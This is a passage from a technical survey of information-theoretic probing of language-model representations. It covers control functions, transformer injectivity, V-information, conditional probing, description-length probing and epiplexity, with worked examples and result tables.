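The inequality applies to averages over the true distribution, so researchers have to estimate the cross-entropy on held-out data. A small test set adds sampling error to that estimate.

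Hewitt and Liang ask whether a probe succeeds because the activations encode the structure or because the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy". A probe that predicts the property well on new sentences has learned the task, and it could only have done so if the activations contained the information.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the dichotomy. They rearranged the same equation as

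H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q),

and pointed out that a low cross-entropy can come from high mutual information or from a probe that fits the true probabilities closely. For a single set of activations this doesn't revive the worry, because the last term can't be negative and so a low enough cross-entropy always requires high mutual information. It does matter when researchers compare layers. Suppose that one layer has 3.0 bits of information and a probe misses 0.2 of them, while another has 2.9 bits and a probe misses only 0.05. The second layer will get the better score despite containing less.

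Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, use this to explain why linear probes often improve with depth even though information can't increase. The linear probe's bound tightens faster than the network loses information. They tested the idea on XLS-R, a 24-layer speech model, by probing for which of 76 words a recording contained. The linear probe's estimate peaked in the middle layers. They then treated all the layers after the one being probed as part of the probe and trained them too. This gave higher estimates and showed that the earlier layers already contained much of the information the linear probe had missed.

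On this view, the curves that Alain and Bengio measured with linear probes show measurement error changing from layer to layer. Supporters of linear probes could accept that description, because they care about how much a linear probe misses as a sign of how much computation the network has left to do.

### Why every network gets the same score

If no two sentences produce the same activations, there must be a function that maps the activations back to the sentence. This function exists even if nobody knows how to compute it, and it could be an enormous lookup table. Pimentel and colleagues make the stronger assumption that no two words in context share a vector, whatever sentences they come from.

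An invertible function leaves mutual information unchanged, so the activations carry exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues present this under the heading "You Know Nothing, BERT" and call it a cynical result. The same argument would apply to any property of the sentence.

The proof never mentions training. It applies equally to a network with random weights, if that network also keeps sentences distinct, and to the plain list of words. A perfect probe would give the same score for all of them. That score would show how far an English sentence determines its own grammar, which is a fact about English. (Causal tests face a parallel problem when researchers put no limit on the alignment maps they use.)

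Othello-GPT illustrates a problem with this view. A list of moves determines the board, so activations that are different for every game determine it too, whether the network is trained or random. A perfect probe would therefore make no errors on either network. Li and colleagues found a large gap between the two, which was strong evidence that training had produced a representation of the board, but the gap appeared only because their probes were limited.

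Using the strongest possible probe still makes sense for finding out whether information has survived, as in the experiment on atomic mass or when checking whether a network has leaked private data. But a researcher asking what a network has worked out already knows that the input contains the answer.

### Control functions and the BERT estimates

Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probing needs a baseline. Instead of replacing the labels with random ones, they removed information from the activations and measured how much this hurt. They call the operation that removes it a control function, c, and define the gain as

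G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)).

The control functions map each word's activations back to the word alone and then represent it with a vector that is the same in every sentence. One version used fastText, an existing collection of word vectors, and another learned a vector for each word from scratch. The gain is the extra information that the activations carry because of context, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence. The data processing inequality guarantees that the gain can't be negative, because the vectors are computed from the activations.

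They estimated gains for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 nonlinear probes with randomly chosen settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. The table gives BERT's estimated gain over fastText as a percentage of the total uncertainty about the labels. A dependency label names the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object.

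| Language | Parts of speech | Dependency labels |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | −2.0 | 3.1 |
| Czech | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| English | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Finnish | −2.0 | 2.2 |
| Indonesian | −0.8 | 8.6 |
| Korean | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Marathi | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Tamil | −3.5 | 1.6 |
| Telugu | −0.1 | 6.2 |
| Turkish | −4.2 | 1.2 |
| Urdu | 2.8 | 8.0 |

BERT beat fastText at part-of-speech tagging in only five of the eleven languages. It beat fastText at dependency labeling in all eleven, but by no more than about 12%. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the part of speech of most words is clear without context, which makes tagging a poor test of how much syntax a language model encodes. BERT is an early model, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

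The negative numbers are still informative, because they should be impossible under the theory. In Turkish, the fastText probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the BERT probe left 0.36. But on Pimentel and colleagues' assumption, anyone with BERT's activations could in principle identify the word, look up its fastText vector and apply the fastText probe. Apart from sampling error, the true uncertainty given BERT is therefore at most 0.23 bits, and at least 0.13 of the 0.36 bits came from the BERT probe's failure to extract information that was available.

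Pimentel and colleagues blame the limited training data. Their probes were the best of 50 but still fell well short of the theory's ideal probe. Their estimates therefore depended partly on how easily a probe of that kind could learn the task from that many examples, so they did not measure total information.

### Whether the two kinds of control are equivalent

Pimentel and colleagues had several objections to control tasks. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in the training data and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, but learning a language involves a lot of memorising, starting with its vocabulary. A control task also gives each word a single tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes real tagging interesting.

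Zhu and Rudzicz argued that the two kinds of control are nevertheless equivalent. Their argument measures selectivity by cross-entropy instead of accuracy. If C is the random label in a control task, then

H_q(C | R) − H_q(T | R) = I(T; R) − I(C; R) + D + constant,

where D is the difference between the Kullback–Leibler terms for the two probes. The estimated gain from a control function has a similar form:

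H_q(T | c(R)) − H_q(T | R) = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) + D′,

where D′ is another difference of the same kind. Zhu and Rudzicz then assume perfect randomisation. The control labels are independent of the activations, so I(C; R) is zero, and the control function leaves nothing useful, so I(T; c(R)) is zero too. Both methods then estimate I(T; R), with errors that differ only by terms unrelated to the activations.

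The algebra is correct, but its assumptions don't match how the inventors of either method used it. Control labels depend only on the word, and the activations largely reveal which word is present, so the activations can contain information about the labels even though the labels were chosen at random. If the labels were independent of the activations, no probe could beat guessing on held-out data, but Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 71.2%. The labels are independent of the activations only on average over many random assignments of tags, whereas a researcher trains and tests a probe on one assignment. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a similar objection after finding that its own method, which prompts the language model to do the task, reached 74.48% on a control task.

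The assumption about control functions also fails. Pimentel and colleagues' controls deliberately keep the word's identity, and in English the fastText vectors alone reduced the uncertainty about parts of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.39.

Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the two criteria on more than 10,000 probe configurations and reported that they "highly agree". The rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. They consider these correlations high because accuracy and cross-entropy agreed about as weakly within each method. It seems more natural to conclude that none of these criteria ranks probes consistently. Although control tasks and control functions have the same mathematical form, a control task measures how much a probe can memorise, while a control function measures what the activations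 add to something simpler.

### Whether different sentences really get different activations

The equal-information result depends on different sentences getting different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues briefly argued that two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to share a vector, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. In a footnote, they say they ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The counting argument doesn't prove that the vectors are distinct, since a network could still map many sentences to the same one. Normalisation and attention both discard information about their inputs.

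Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, supplied a proof for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models, in which each position sees only earlier text. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. They proved that, with probability one, the map from prompts to the activations at the last word or word fragment is injective. The argument goes as follows:

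1. Fix two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their activations as a function of the network's weights.
2. If the network's components are smooth enough (technically, real-analytic), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, as a curve has no area.
3. Some choice of weights separates the two prompts, so the first possibility is out.
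4. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the weights that confuse any pair also have no volume. Random initial weights miss that set with probability one.
5. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it can't squash a region with volume into a set without any, so training preserves the result.

The proof covers GELU, a common smooth nonlinear function, but not ReLU, which has a kink at zero. It also doesn't cover BERT, because BERT reads text in both directions. Someone could also build a network for which the result is false, for instance by giving two words the same initial vector.

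Nikolaou and colleagues then compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no collisions. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 in the last, far above their collision threshold of one millionth. They also recovered exact prompts from activations. Since the activations at each position depend only on the text so far, their algorithm tries possible next tokens (words or word fragments) until one reproduces the recorded activations, then moves to the next position. For GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, in 28 seconds on average.

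This procedure had access to the activations at every position and ran the network repeatedly. Recovering the prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. They conclude that missing information can't be the reason a probe fails. That's right where the theorem holds, and it means that a researcher can't tell from the presence of information how much work is needed to extract it.

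The theorem doesn't account for the fact that computers store numbers with limited precision. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per position, and at 16 bits each they can take at most 2^65,536 combinations of values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more possible 3,900-token prompts than that, so some of them must share a final vector. But nearly all of those prompts would be gibberish, and a useful test has to use realistic text.

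von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, did this with a collection of web pages and film reviews. He first proved that a set of activations can tolerate any error smaller than half the smallest gap between them. Two points that each move less than half the distance between them can't meet, but if both move exactly halfway, they can land on the same spot. He then rounded the activations of Llama and Qwen models to see when collisions appeared. There were none at the usual 16 bits or at 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. His rounding method was crude, with one scale for a whole layer, so a better one might have avoided some of these.

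At ordinary precision, rounding can erase the difference between some prompts. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that, if the influence of position fades with distance, repeating the last token of a sequence changes the final activations less and less as the sequence gets longer. This happens because of averaging. The average of n ones and a single zero is n/(n + 1), and a second zero makes it n/(n + 2). The two averages always differ, but only by about 1/n. In a common 16-bit format, numbers just below 1 are 1/256 apart, so with more than about 250 ones, the two averages can round to the same value.

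Barbero and colleagues found that in Gemma 7B the difference approached the limit of machine precision after about 50 repeated digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the activations apart. The shrinking difference is compatible with Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees that the difference is above zero but doesn't specify its size. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) draws a similar distinction between strict invertibility, which transformers lack, and invertibility on the inputs they actually receive.

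Occasional collisions hardly change the equal-information result. The information lost about any property is at most H(S | R), the remaining uncertainty about which sentence S produced the activations R. If one sentence in a thousand shared its activations with one other, equally likely sentence, the loss would be at most a thousandth of a bit. On ordinary text, a perfect probe would still reveal almost nothing about the network. Noise matters more for anything that has to use the activations, because it can hide a property that depends on very small differences between them.

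### From total information to ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues suggested that BERT's value might lie in making syntactic information easier to extract. They urged researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously but did not attempt a definition themselves. They noted that counting a probe's layers wouldn't be enough, since a single hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function.

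One measure, from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), is the number of bits needed to send someone the correct labels when they already have the activations, including the bits needed to describe or learn the probe. A large probe that memorises arbitrary labels therefore requires more bits, because of either its size or the number of examples it needs. The method separated real tasks from control tasks without the tuning that selectivity requires.

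In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) described the conclusion they had reached with others a year earlier as "rather unintuitive" and traced it to the assumption that the probe knows the true probabilities. With unlimited data and computation, they wrote, there would be no point in using a pretrained network. They replaced mutual information with a measure of how much the activations improve the predictions of a learner that has seen only N labelled examples.

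This quantity doesn't obey the data processing inequality, so a layer can increase it by making a property easier to learn. It can also be negative. With very few examples, the learner overfit because BERT's vectors are long, and it predicted worse than it would have from the overall label frequencies alone. With plenty of English data, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, did best.

As the number of examples grows, the measure approaches ordinary mutual information if the learner can represent the true probabilities. Every network that keeps sentences distinct then gets the same score again. If the learner can't represent those probabilities, the measure approaches V-information, which remains limited however much data there is.

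## The view that information is relative to a limited reader

Pimentel and Cotterell made mutual information more realistic by limiting the data a probe learns from. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had already limited the set of functions that may make the predictions instead. They called the result V-information, which is how much uncertainty about a property, in bits, a particular kind of reader could remove by using the activations. A reader here is anything that extracts information from activations, such as a probe, a later layer of the network or a downstream brain area.

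### Predictive families and V-entropy

A reader's predictive family, V, is the set of functions the reader can use. Given activations r, each function f in V assigns a probability f[r](t) to every possible value t of the property. Each function must also assign probabilities when there are no activations to read, which Xu and colleagues write as an empty input, ∅. For linear probes with a softmax, V contains one function for every choice of weights and constants.

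The family V must satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. If a function in V returns certain probabilities for some input, V must also contain a function that returns those probabilities for every input, including the empty one. Linear probes meet this condition because setting the weights to zero leaves only the constant terms.

The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average loss that functions in the family can reach or approach:

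H_V(T | R) = inf E[−log₂ f[R](T)], over all f in V.

The loss is the cross-entropy that researchers already use to train probes. The infimum, inf, is the greatest lower bound on the average loss, which may be a value that no single function attains. The V-entropy H_V(T) is the same quantity with the empty input, and V-information is the difference:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

This has the same form as mutual information, with the best achievable loss in place of the entropy. Optional ignorance keeps it from being negative. V contains a function that takes the activations and still returns the probabilities that work best without them, so access to the activations can't make the best reader worse.

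V-information can depend on which of two variables is predicted from the other, whereas mutual information is the same in both directions. For example, cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone can tell, hard to reverse. A reader with limited computing time can predict the output of such a function from its input much better than the input from the output.

### Why computation can create V-information

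Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with intercepted messages encrypted with RSA, a standard public-key method. The reader wants to predict something about their content, such as the topic. With unlimited computation, anyone could recover the plain text from the encrypted text, so the two have the same mutual information with the topic. For a family of ordinary language-processing functions, however, the encrypted text has almost no V-information about the topic and the plain text has plenty, so decryption creates V-information.

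This is consistent with the data processing inequality. Applying a function f to processed activations g(R) is the same as applying the combined function "g, then f" to the original activations R. If V contains every such combination, the reader could already make the same predictions from R, and processing gains nothing. The family of all functions contains every combination, which is why processing can't raise mutual information. A limited family may leave some out, and processing can then allow predictions that the reader couldn't make from R.

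This is why a purely linear layer can't help a linear probe, while a layer with a ReLU can.

Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment on sequences of video frames, which resemble a network's successive layers. Each video had 20 frames and showed two digits moving by fixed rules, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information, and an algorithm based on mutual information could not put the frames in order. With an image-modelling network as the reader, V-information tended to be higher between nearby frames, and they could use it to recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart. The relationship between V-information and distance was irregular, which they attributed to overfitting.

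### Familiar quantities as special cases

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information, because the best function returns the true probabilities and the Kullback–Leibler term that separates a probe's loss from the true conditional entropy vanishes. If V is smaller, part of that term may remain even for the best reader. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) calls this remainder the V-entropy gap. Pimentel and colleagues treat this gap as an error to eliminate, but for someone who cares about accessibility, it measures how much of the uncertainty comes from the reader's limits.

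Another choice of V gives R². Suppose the property is a number, and each function predicts a bell curve with variance ½ centred on a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The negative logarithm of the bell curve's density is the squared error plus a constant. Without the activations, the best centre is the average, and the expected squared error is the variance of T. With them, it is the variance left over after linear regression. The constants cancel, so

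I_V(R → T) = Var(T) − leftover variance = R² × Var(T),

measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

In the experiment on atomic mass, ridge regression failed and gradient-boosted trees succeeded. On this view, both results can be correct, because the adjusted activations had essentially no V-information about atomic mass for linear readers and a lot for trees.

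### Estimating it from data

Mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate for long vectors. V-information is easier, and Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error when a researcher estimates it from N examples. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error is at most

4𝓡 + 2B √(2 log(1/δ) / N).

Here B limits the size of the log-probabilities, and 𝓡 is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random noise on N examples. For many families 𝓡 shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as much data halves the bound. A more flexible family has a higher 𝓡 and needs more data, for much the same reason that large probes do well on control tasks.

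The guarantee can be loose. Xu and colleagues derive an explicit bound for linear Gaussian readers. If the activations and the property are vectors of length at most 1, V-information can't exceed half a nat. But with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound only guarantees that the estimate is within about 0.3 nats of the true value. With a million examples, this margin falls to 0.03 nats.

The bound also assumes that training finds the best function in the family. This is reasonable for a linear probe, because training one is a convex problem. For a family as large as a language model's, *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees this, and the researcher is assuming that the trained model is the best one.

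### Exclusive-or, measured in bits

In the two-bit example, y is 1 when the bits a and b differ. The V-information that (a, b) carries about y depends on the reader. It is 1 bit for an unrestricted reader, which can compute y from a and b, and 0 for a linear reader with a softmax.

To see why, note that with two labels this reader's prediction depends on a single score, s = w₁a + w₂b + c. Its loss is log₂(1 + e⁻ˢ) when the bits differ and log₂(1 + eˢ) when they match. Both curves are convex, so the average loss over several points is at least the loss at their average score. The pairs that differ, (0, 1) and (1, 0), have an average of (½, ½). So do the pairs that match, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The average score is therefore the same number m in both classes, and the reader's loss is at least

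½ log₂(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + ½ log₂(1 + eᵐ) = ½ log₂(2 + eᵐ + e⁻ᵐ) ≥ ½ log₂ 4 = 1.

A reader that ignores the bits and always answers "one half" already achieves a loss of 1 bit. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves the general rule that linear softmax readers do no better than a reader that ignores its input if and only if every class has the same average activations.

Adding the coordinate ab lets a linear reader compute the score k(a + b − 2ab − ½), which equals k/2 when the bits differ and −k/2 when they match. The loss is therefore log₂(1 + e^(−k/2)) in all four cases, which is 0.45 bits at k = 2 and about 0.01 at k = 10. No finite k brings the loss to zero, but its infimum is zero, so V-information is 1 bit in the limit. The estimation bound doesn't cover this limit because it requires log-probabilities to have a maximum size B, and here their size grows indefinitely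 with k.

Yet the best linear classifier on (a, b) gets 75% of cases right, even though the V-information is zero. The rule "answer 'differs' if a + b is at least ½" fails only at (1, 1), but that point is the farthest from the boundary, so a softmax makes the reader most confident there. With the score a + b − ½, the average loss is 1.13 bits, which is worse than ignoring the input.

A slightly different linear reader avoids this penalty. It compares the weighted sum with a threshold and returns one fixed probability for each side. The pair (0, 0) is alone on its side, so the reader returns 0 there. On the other side, the two values differ in two of the three pairs, so it returns ⅔. Its average loss is 0.69 bits, and its V-information is 0.31 bits.

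| Activations | Reader | V-information about y, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | Unrestricted | 1 |
| (a, b) | Linear, with a softmax | 0 |
| (a, b) | Linear, with a threshold and a probability for each side | 0.31 |
| (a, b, ab) | Linear, with a softmax | 1 (in the limit) |

Researchers would normally call both of the limited readers in the table linear. The word "linear" is therefore not precise enough to specify V.

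V-information also has a version for single examples, called pointwise V-information. It is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer with the activations, minus the logarithm of the probability it gives without them. For the threshold reader, it is 1 bit at (0, 0), 0.42 bits at both (0, 1) and (1, 0), and −0.58 bits at (1, 1), for an average of 0.31 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* notes that the pointwise version can be negative, meaning that the reader would have done better on that example by ignoring the input.

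Accuracy can also miss information that V-information detects. Suppose the answer is "yes" in 90% of cases, and the activations divide the cases into two equal groups, with 100% "yes" in one and 80% in the other. The best guess is "yes" in both groups, so accuracy stays at 90%, but the uncertainty falls from 0.47 to 0.36 bits.

### Zero for one reader is not zero for others

Some researchers aim for zero V-information. They edit activations until no reader in a chosen family can predict something sensitive, such as a person's gender, and hope that later stages of the system can't use it either.

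In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) show how this can fail even if every later stage is a linear classifier. In their example, four clusters of points, one in each quadrant, are labelled by exclusive-or, so a linear softmax reader gets no V-information about the label. But a four-way linear classifier can identify the quadrant, and a second linear classifier can read the label from its prediction. Choosing the highest-scoring class is a nonlinear step, which is enough to create the missing information. They prove that a two-way classifier can't leak information in this way, but only for a family of models that already round their predictions to two fixed probabilities.

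Xu and colleagues found a similar problem with nonlinear readers. They trained representations of people's records to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, then tested the representations with other families. On all three datasets, the family used in training could extract little about the attribute, but other families could extract more.

### Conditional probing

A layer's V-information doesn't show how much of it was already available from the input. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore measure what a layer R adds to a baseline B:

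I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R).

The method trains one probe on the baseline joined to the layer's activations and another on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. The estimate is the difference between their losses on held-out data.

Researchers more often train one probe on the layer and another on the baseline and subtract the scores, which estimates H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | R). This penalises the layer for anything it has lost. For example, a layer might encode a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it unclear. Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe on this layer would do worse than a probe on the words, even though the layer contains exactly the information the words lack. Hewitt and colleagues point out that Pimentel and colleagues' control functions also compare separate probes in practice.

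In the two-bit example, suppose the baseline is (a, b) and the layer contains only the product ab. The conditional mutual information is zero, because a reader that can multiply gains nothing from the product. The conditional V-information for linear softmax readers is 1 bit. Separate probes would give a value of only 0.31 bits for the product, because on its own it determines the answer only when both bits are 1. Conditional V-information is therefore close to what supporters of linear probes want to measure, namely how much of the computation the network has done for a linear reader.

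Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo with linear softmax probes, using its context-independent word embeddings as the baseline. The table gives V-information in bits for the two layers above the embeddings.

| Property | Layer 1, separate probes | Layer 2, separate probes | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
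| Part of speech, fine | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Hewitt and Liang had suspected that the first layer looked better for parts of speech partly because it made the word itself easier to identify. The conditional figures support this, since the first layer's lead on coarse parts of speech falls from 0.04 bits to 0.02 once both probes have the embeddings.

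In theory, the conditional figure can't be lower than the one from separate probes, because a reader with both inputs could ignore the baseline. For sentiment at the first layer, it is 0.01 bits lower, so differences of that size are probably estimation error.

The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above its embeddings. Separate probes suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the embeddings fades, while the part that depends on context lasts much deeper into the network. For dependency labels, conditioning reduced the differences between layers, and for named entities and sentiment it did not change the trend.

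*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) builds on this method but replaces the earlier-layer baseline with a floor and a ceiling. The researcher declares in advance what information the scientific question takes for granted. The floor is how well that information alone predicts the property, and the ceiling is how well the full input could predict it. A score of 0.6 is impressive if the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.65, but not if the floor is 0.58.

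### Description length and the effort of learning

V-information depends on the best function in the family, however hard it is to find. Description-length probing also takes into account how hard it is to find. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov imagine Alice sending the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible, when both have the activations.

In their online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. For the first block she treats all K labels as equally likely, at a cost of log₂ K bits each. She and Bob then train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use the probes' probabilities to encode the next block, where a label with probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain after every block. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probes learn it early and the remaining blocks cost little. The total is

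L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(block i + 1),

where t₁ is the size of the first block and p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Their other method, the variational code, sends a description of the probe's weights as well as the labels, so a complicated probe costs more.

This turns the yes-or-no verdict on exclusive-or into a matter of degree. With only (a, b), a linear probe needs about 1 bit per label throughout the message. A nonlinear probe needs extra bits while it learns the rule and almost none afterward. Over a long message, (a, b) and (a, b, ab) differ for a nonlinear probe only in how many bits it takes to learn each rule.

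Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech and control tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. These are the accuracies and online code lengths:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, parts of speech (%) | Accuracy, control (%) | Kilobits, parts of speech | Kilobits, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
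| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the control task, whose labels are meaningless, than on the real task, but the control labels took far more bits to send. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy on this layer was higher for the control task in eight cases, but the code was shorter for the real task in all ten. The variational method also removed unneeded units from the probe. For the first layer, it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's hidden layers for the real task, and 272 and 260 for the control task.

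They also compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above the embeddings were random. The online code for parts of speech (on a different collection of text) took 462 kilobits from the embeddings, 294 from the random network's first layer and 192 from the trained network's first layer. The random layer therefore saved 168 kilobits, which is 62% of the 270 saved by the trained layer. Some of this saving is expected, because even random layers mix in information about neighbouring words. But a fall in code length isn't evidence of learning unless it is compared with the fall for a random network.

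For labelling phrases, such as noun phrases, the random layers gave 12% of the saving when measured with the online code, but 53% with the variational code. Voita and Titov stress that their two methods agree. The methods do usually agree on which layer is better, but these figures suggest that the sizes of the differences are less reliable.

Hewitt and colleagues note that a researcher who measures description length still has to pick a type of probe to train, and that the penalty for complexity plays much the same role as a choice of V. The measures of Voita and Titov and of Pimentel and Cotterell have the advantage of accounting for how much data a reader has learned from, which V-information ignores. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023), in *Probing Graph Representations*, preferred Pimentel and Cotterell's measure for a similar reason when studying networks that model molecules.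 They estimated it with linear predictors trained on larger and larger datasets, and they too found that randomly initialised networks encoded some properties as well as trained ones did.

### Comparing representations

Researchers have also used limited readers to ask whether two networks represent the same things. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, start from model stitching, which feeds one network's activations through a small adapter into the later layers of another. They prove that the loss this adds, compared with the second network's own activations, is a conditional V-information, with a family that depends on the adapters allowed. (If the adapter improves on the original activations, the V-information is zero.)

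Similarity then depends on the reader. To an unrestricted reader, (a, b) and (a, b, ab) are equivalent. A linear adapter can turn the triple into the pair by dropping the product, but it can't compute the product to go the other way. Almudévar and Ortega therefore recommend testing stitching in both directions. They also argue that several standard similarity measures, such as centred kernel alignment, estimate usable information for particular families of readers, so two representations that look different by one of these measures may be equivalent for a more flexible reader.

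### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes two criticisms of V-entropy. First, V-entropy limits the time a function takes to make a prediction but not the time needed to find that function, so the best function in V may be one that no realistic amount of training would produce. Second, it measures only how unpredictable the data remain, not how much structure a learner has to absorb to predict them.

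Their alternative considers every program P that can calculate the probability of some data X within a fixed time limit, and chooses the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

|P| is the program's length in bits. For the winning program, this length is the epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and the second term is the time-bounded entropy. The first represents structure and the second represents whatever looks random within the time limit. A conditional version applies to predicting labels from inputs.

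Finzi and colleagues illustrate the distinction by training language models on rows of 64 cells, each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models were given the starting row and had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under any such rule, the starting row completely determines the answer, so in Shannon's terms there is no uncertainty. With rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the result, and both measures were low. With rule 30, they made no progress, so the time-bounded entropy was high and the epiplexity was low. With rule 54, they kept improving as they used more computation, and the epiplexity was high.

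The order of the data can matter too. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games written with the final board position either after the moves or before them. Mutual information and entropy are the same for both orders. Working out the board from the moves is straightforward, but the reverse is hard. Both the time-bounded entropy and the epiplexity were higher when the board came first, except with small amounts of computation. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the harder order makes the model learn more about board positions.

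The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area under a model's training-loss curve above its final loss. Voita and Titov had used much the same method to separate the number of bits needed to describe a probe from the number needed to describe the labels. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate isn't rigorous. It is typically several times larger than the estimate from their stricter method, but the two tend to rank datasets similarly.

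Epiplexity is designed for choosing training data, where more structure is usually better. A property that is easy to read from activations should have little of either quantity given those activations. But this standard is much more permissive than the linear one. A general-purpose program can compare two bits in a few instructions, so (a, b) and (a, b, ab) would get nearly the same score. A linear softmax reader gets all the information about whether the bits match from (a, b, ab), but none from (a, b).

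### Which family is the right one?

V-information makes the linear criterion a precise claim about one choice of V, the family of linear probes. The view of Pimentel and colleagues corresponds to another choice, the family of all functions. If a family allows every constant prediction, as softmax probes do, adding functions to it never lowers V-information. A family of only constants gives zero, and the family of all functions gives the mutual information. The definition does not determine which family between these extremes a researcher should use.

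Hewitt and colleagues "intentionally avoid claims" about the correct family V, and say that researchers should choose it for reasons outside the theory. They suggest treating V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. For example, earlier work on syntax trees hypothesized that distances in the tree match squared distances between activations after a linear transformation, and other researchers later proposed different geometries. A low score then counts against the proposed encoding but doesn't show that the property is absent. The Othello results can sensibly be read this way, since linear probes failed when the labels were black and white but succeeded when they were mine and yours.

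Xu and colleagues regard the need to state a family as an advantage, because it makes assumptions explicit. Stating the family does clear up some disputes, including the one over atomic mass, where the two sides would be describing different readers. But the claim that a network has computed a property is about the network, while many of the usual reasons for choosing linear readers are about the researcher's convenience. Linear readers are easy to train, need less data, and give results that are easier to interpret. These reasons don't explain why a property should count as computed if a weighted sum can recover it, but not if recovering it takes one multiplication.

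V-information also describes the best reader in a family, which may not be the one in use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems that both have 1 bit of V-information, although one is always right and the other is wrong half the time. A neural network's readers in use are its own later layers, which suggests choosing V to match them, but even then a fitted probe and the network may disagree. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares a trained linear probe with a language model's own output layer on the same activations, and treats any advantage for the probe as information that the model hasn't yet fully expressed in its output. Both readers take weighted sums, but the researcher fitted the probe's weights to predict the property, while the output layer uses only the weights the model learned.

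## The view that the network's own components set the standard

V-information leaves the choice of probe to the researcher. One way to choose is to look at the network itself, which can only use its activations through the components that receive them. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes using a probe with exactly the same architecture as a component to estimate how much information that component could extract. Two years earlier, the same researchers had argued for using the strongest possible probe.

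In practice, the researcher keeps the component's formula, replaces its weights with random ones, and trains them to predict the property from the activations that the component receives. The predictive family V is then the set of functions the component could compute with some choice of weights. The best function in V may extract less information about the property than the activations contain, but more than the component extracts with its actual weights.

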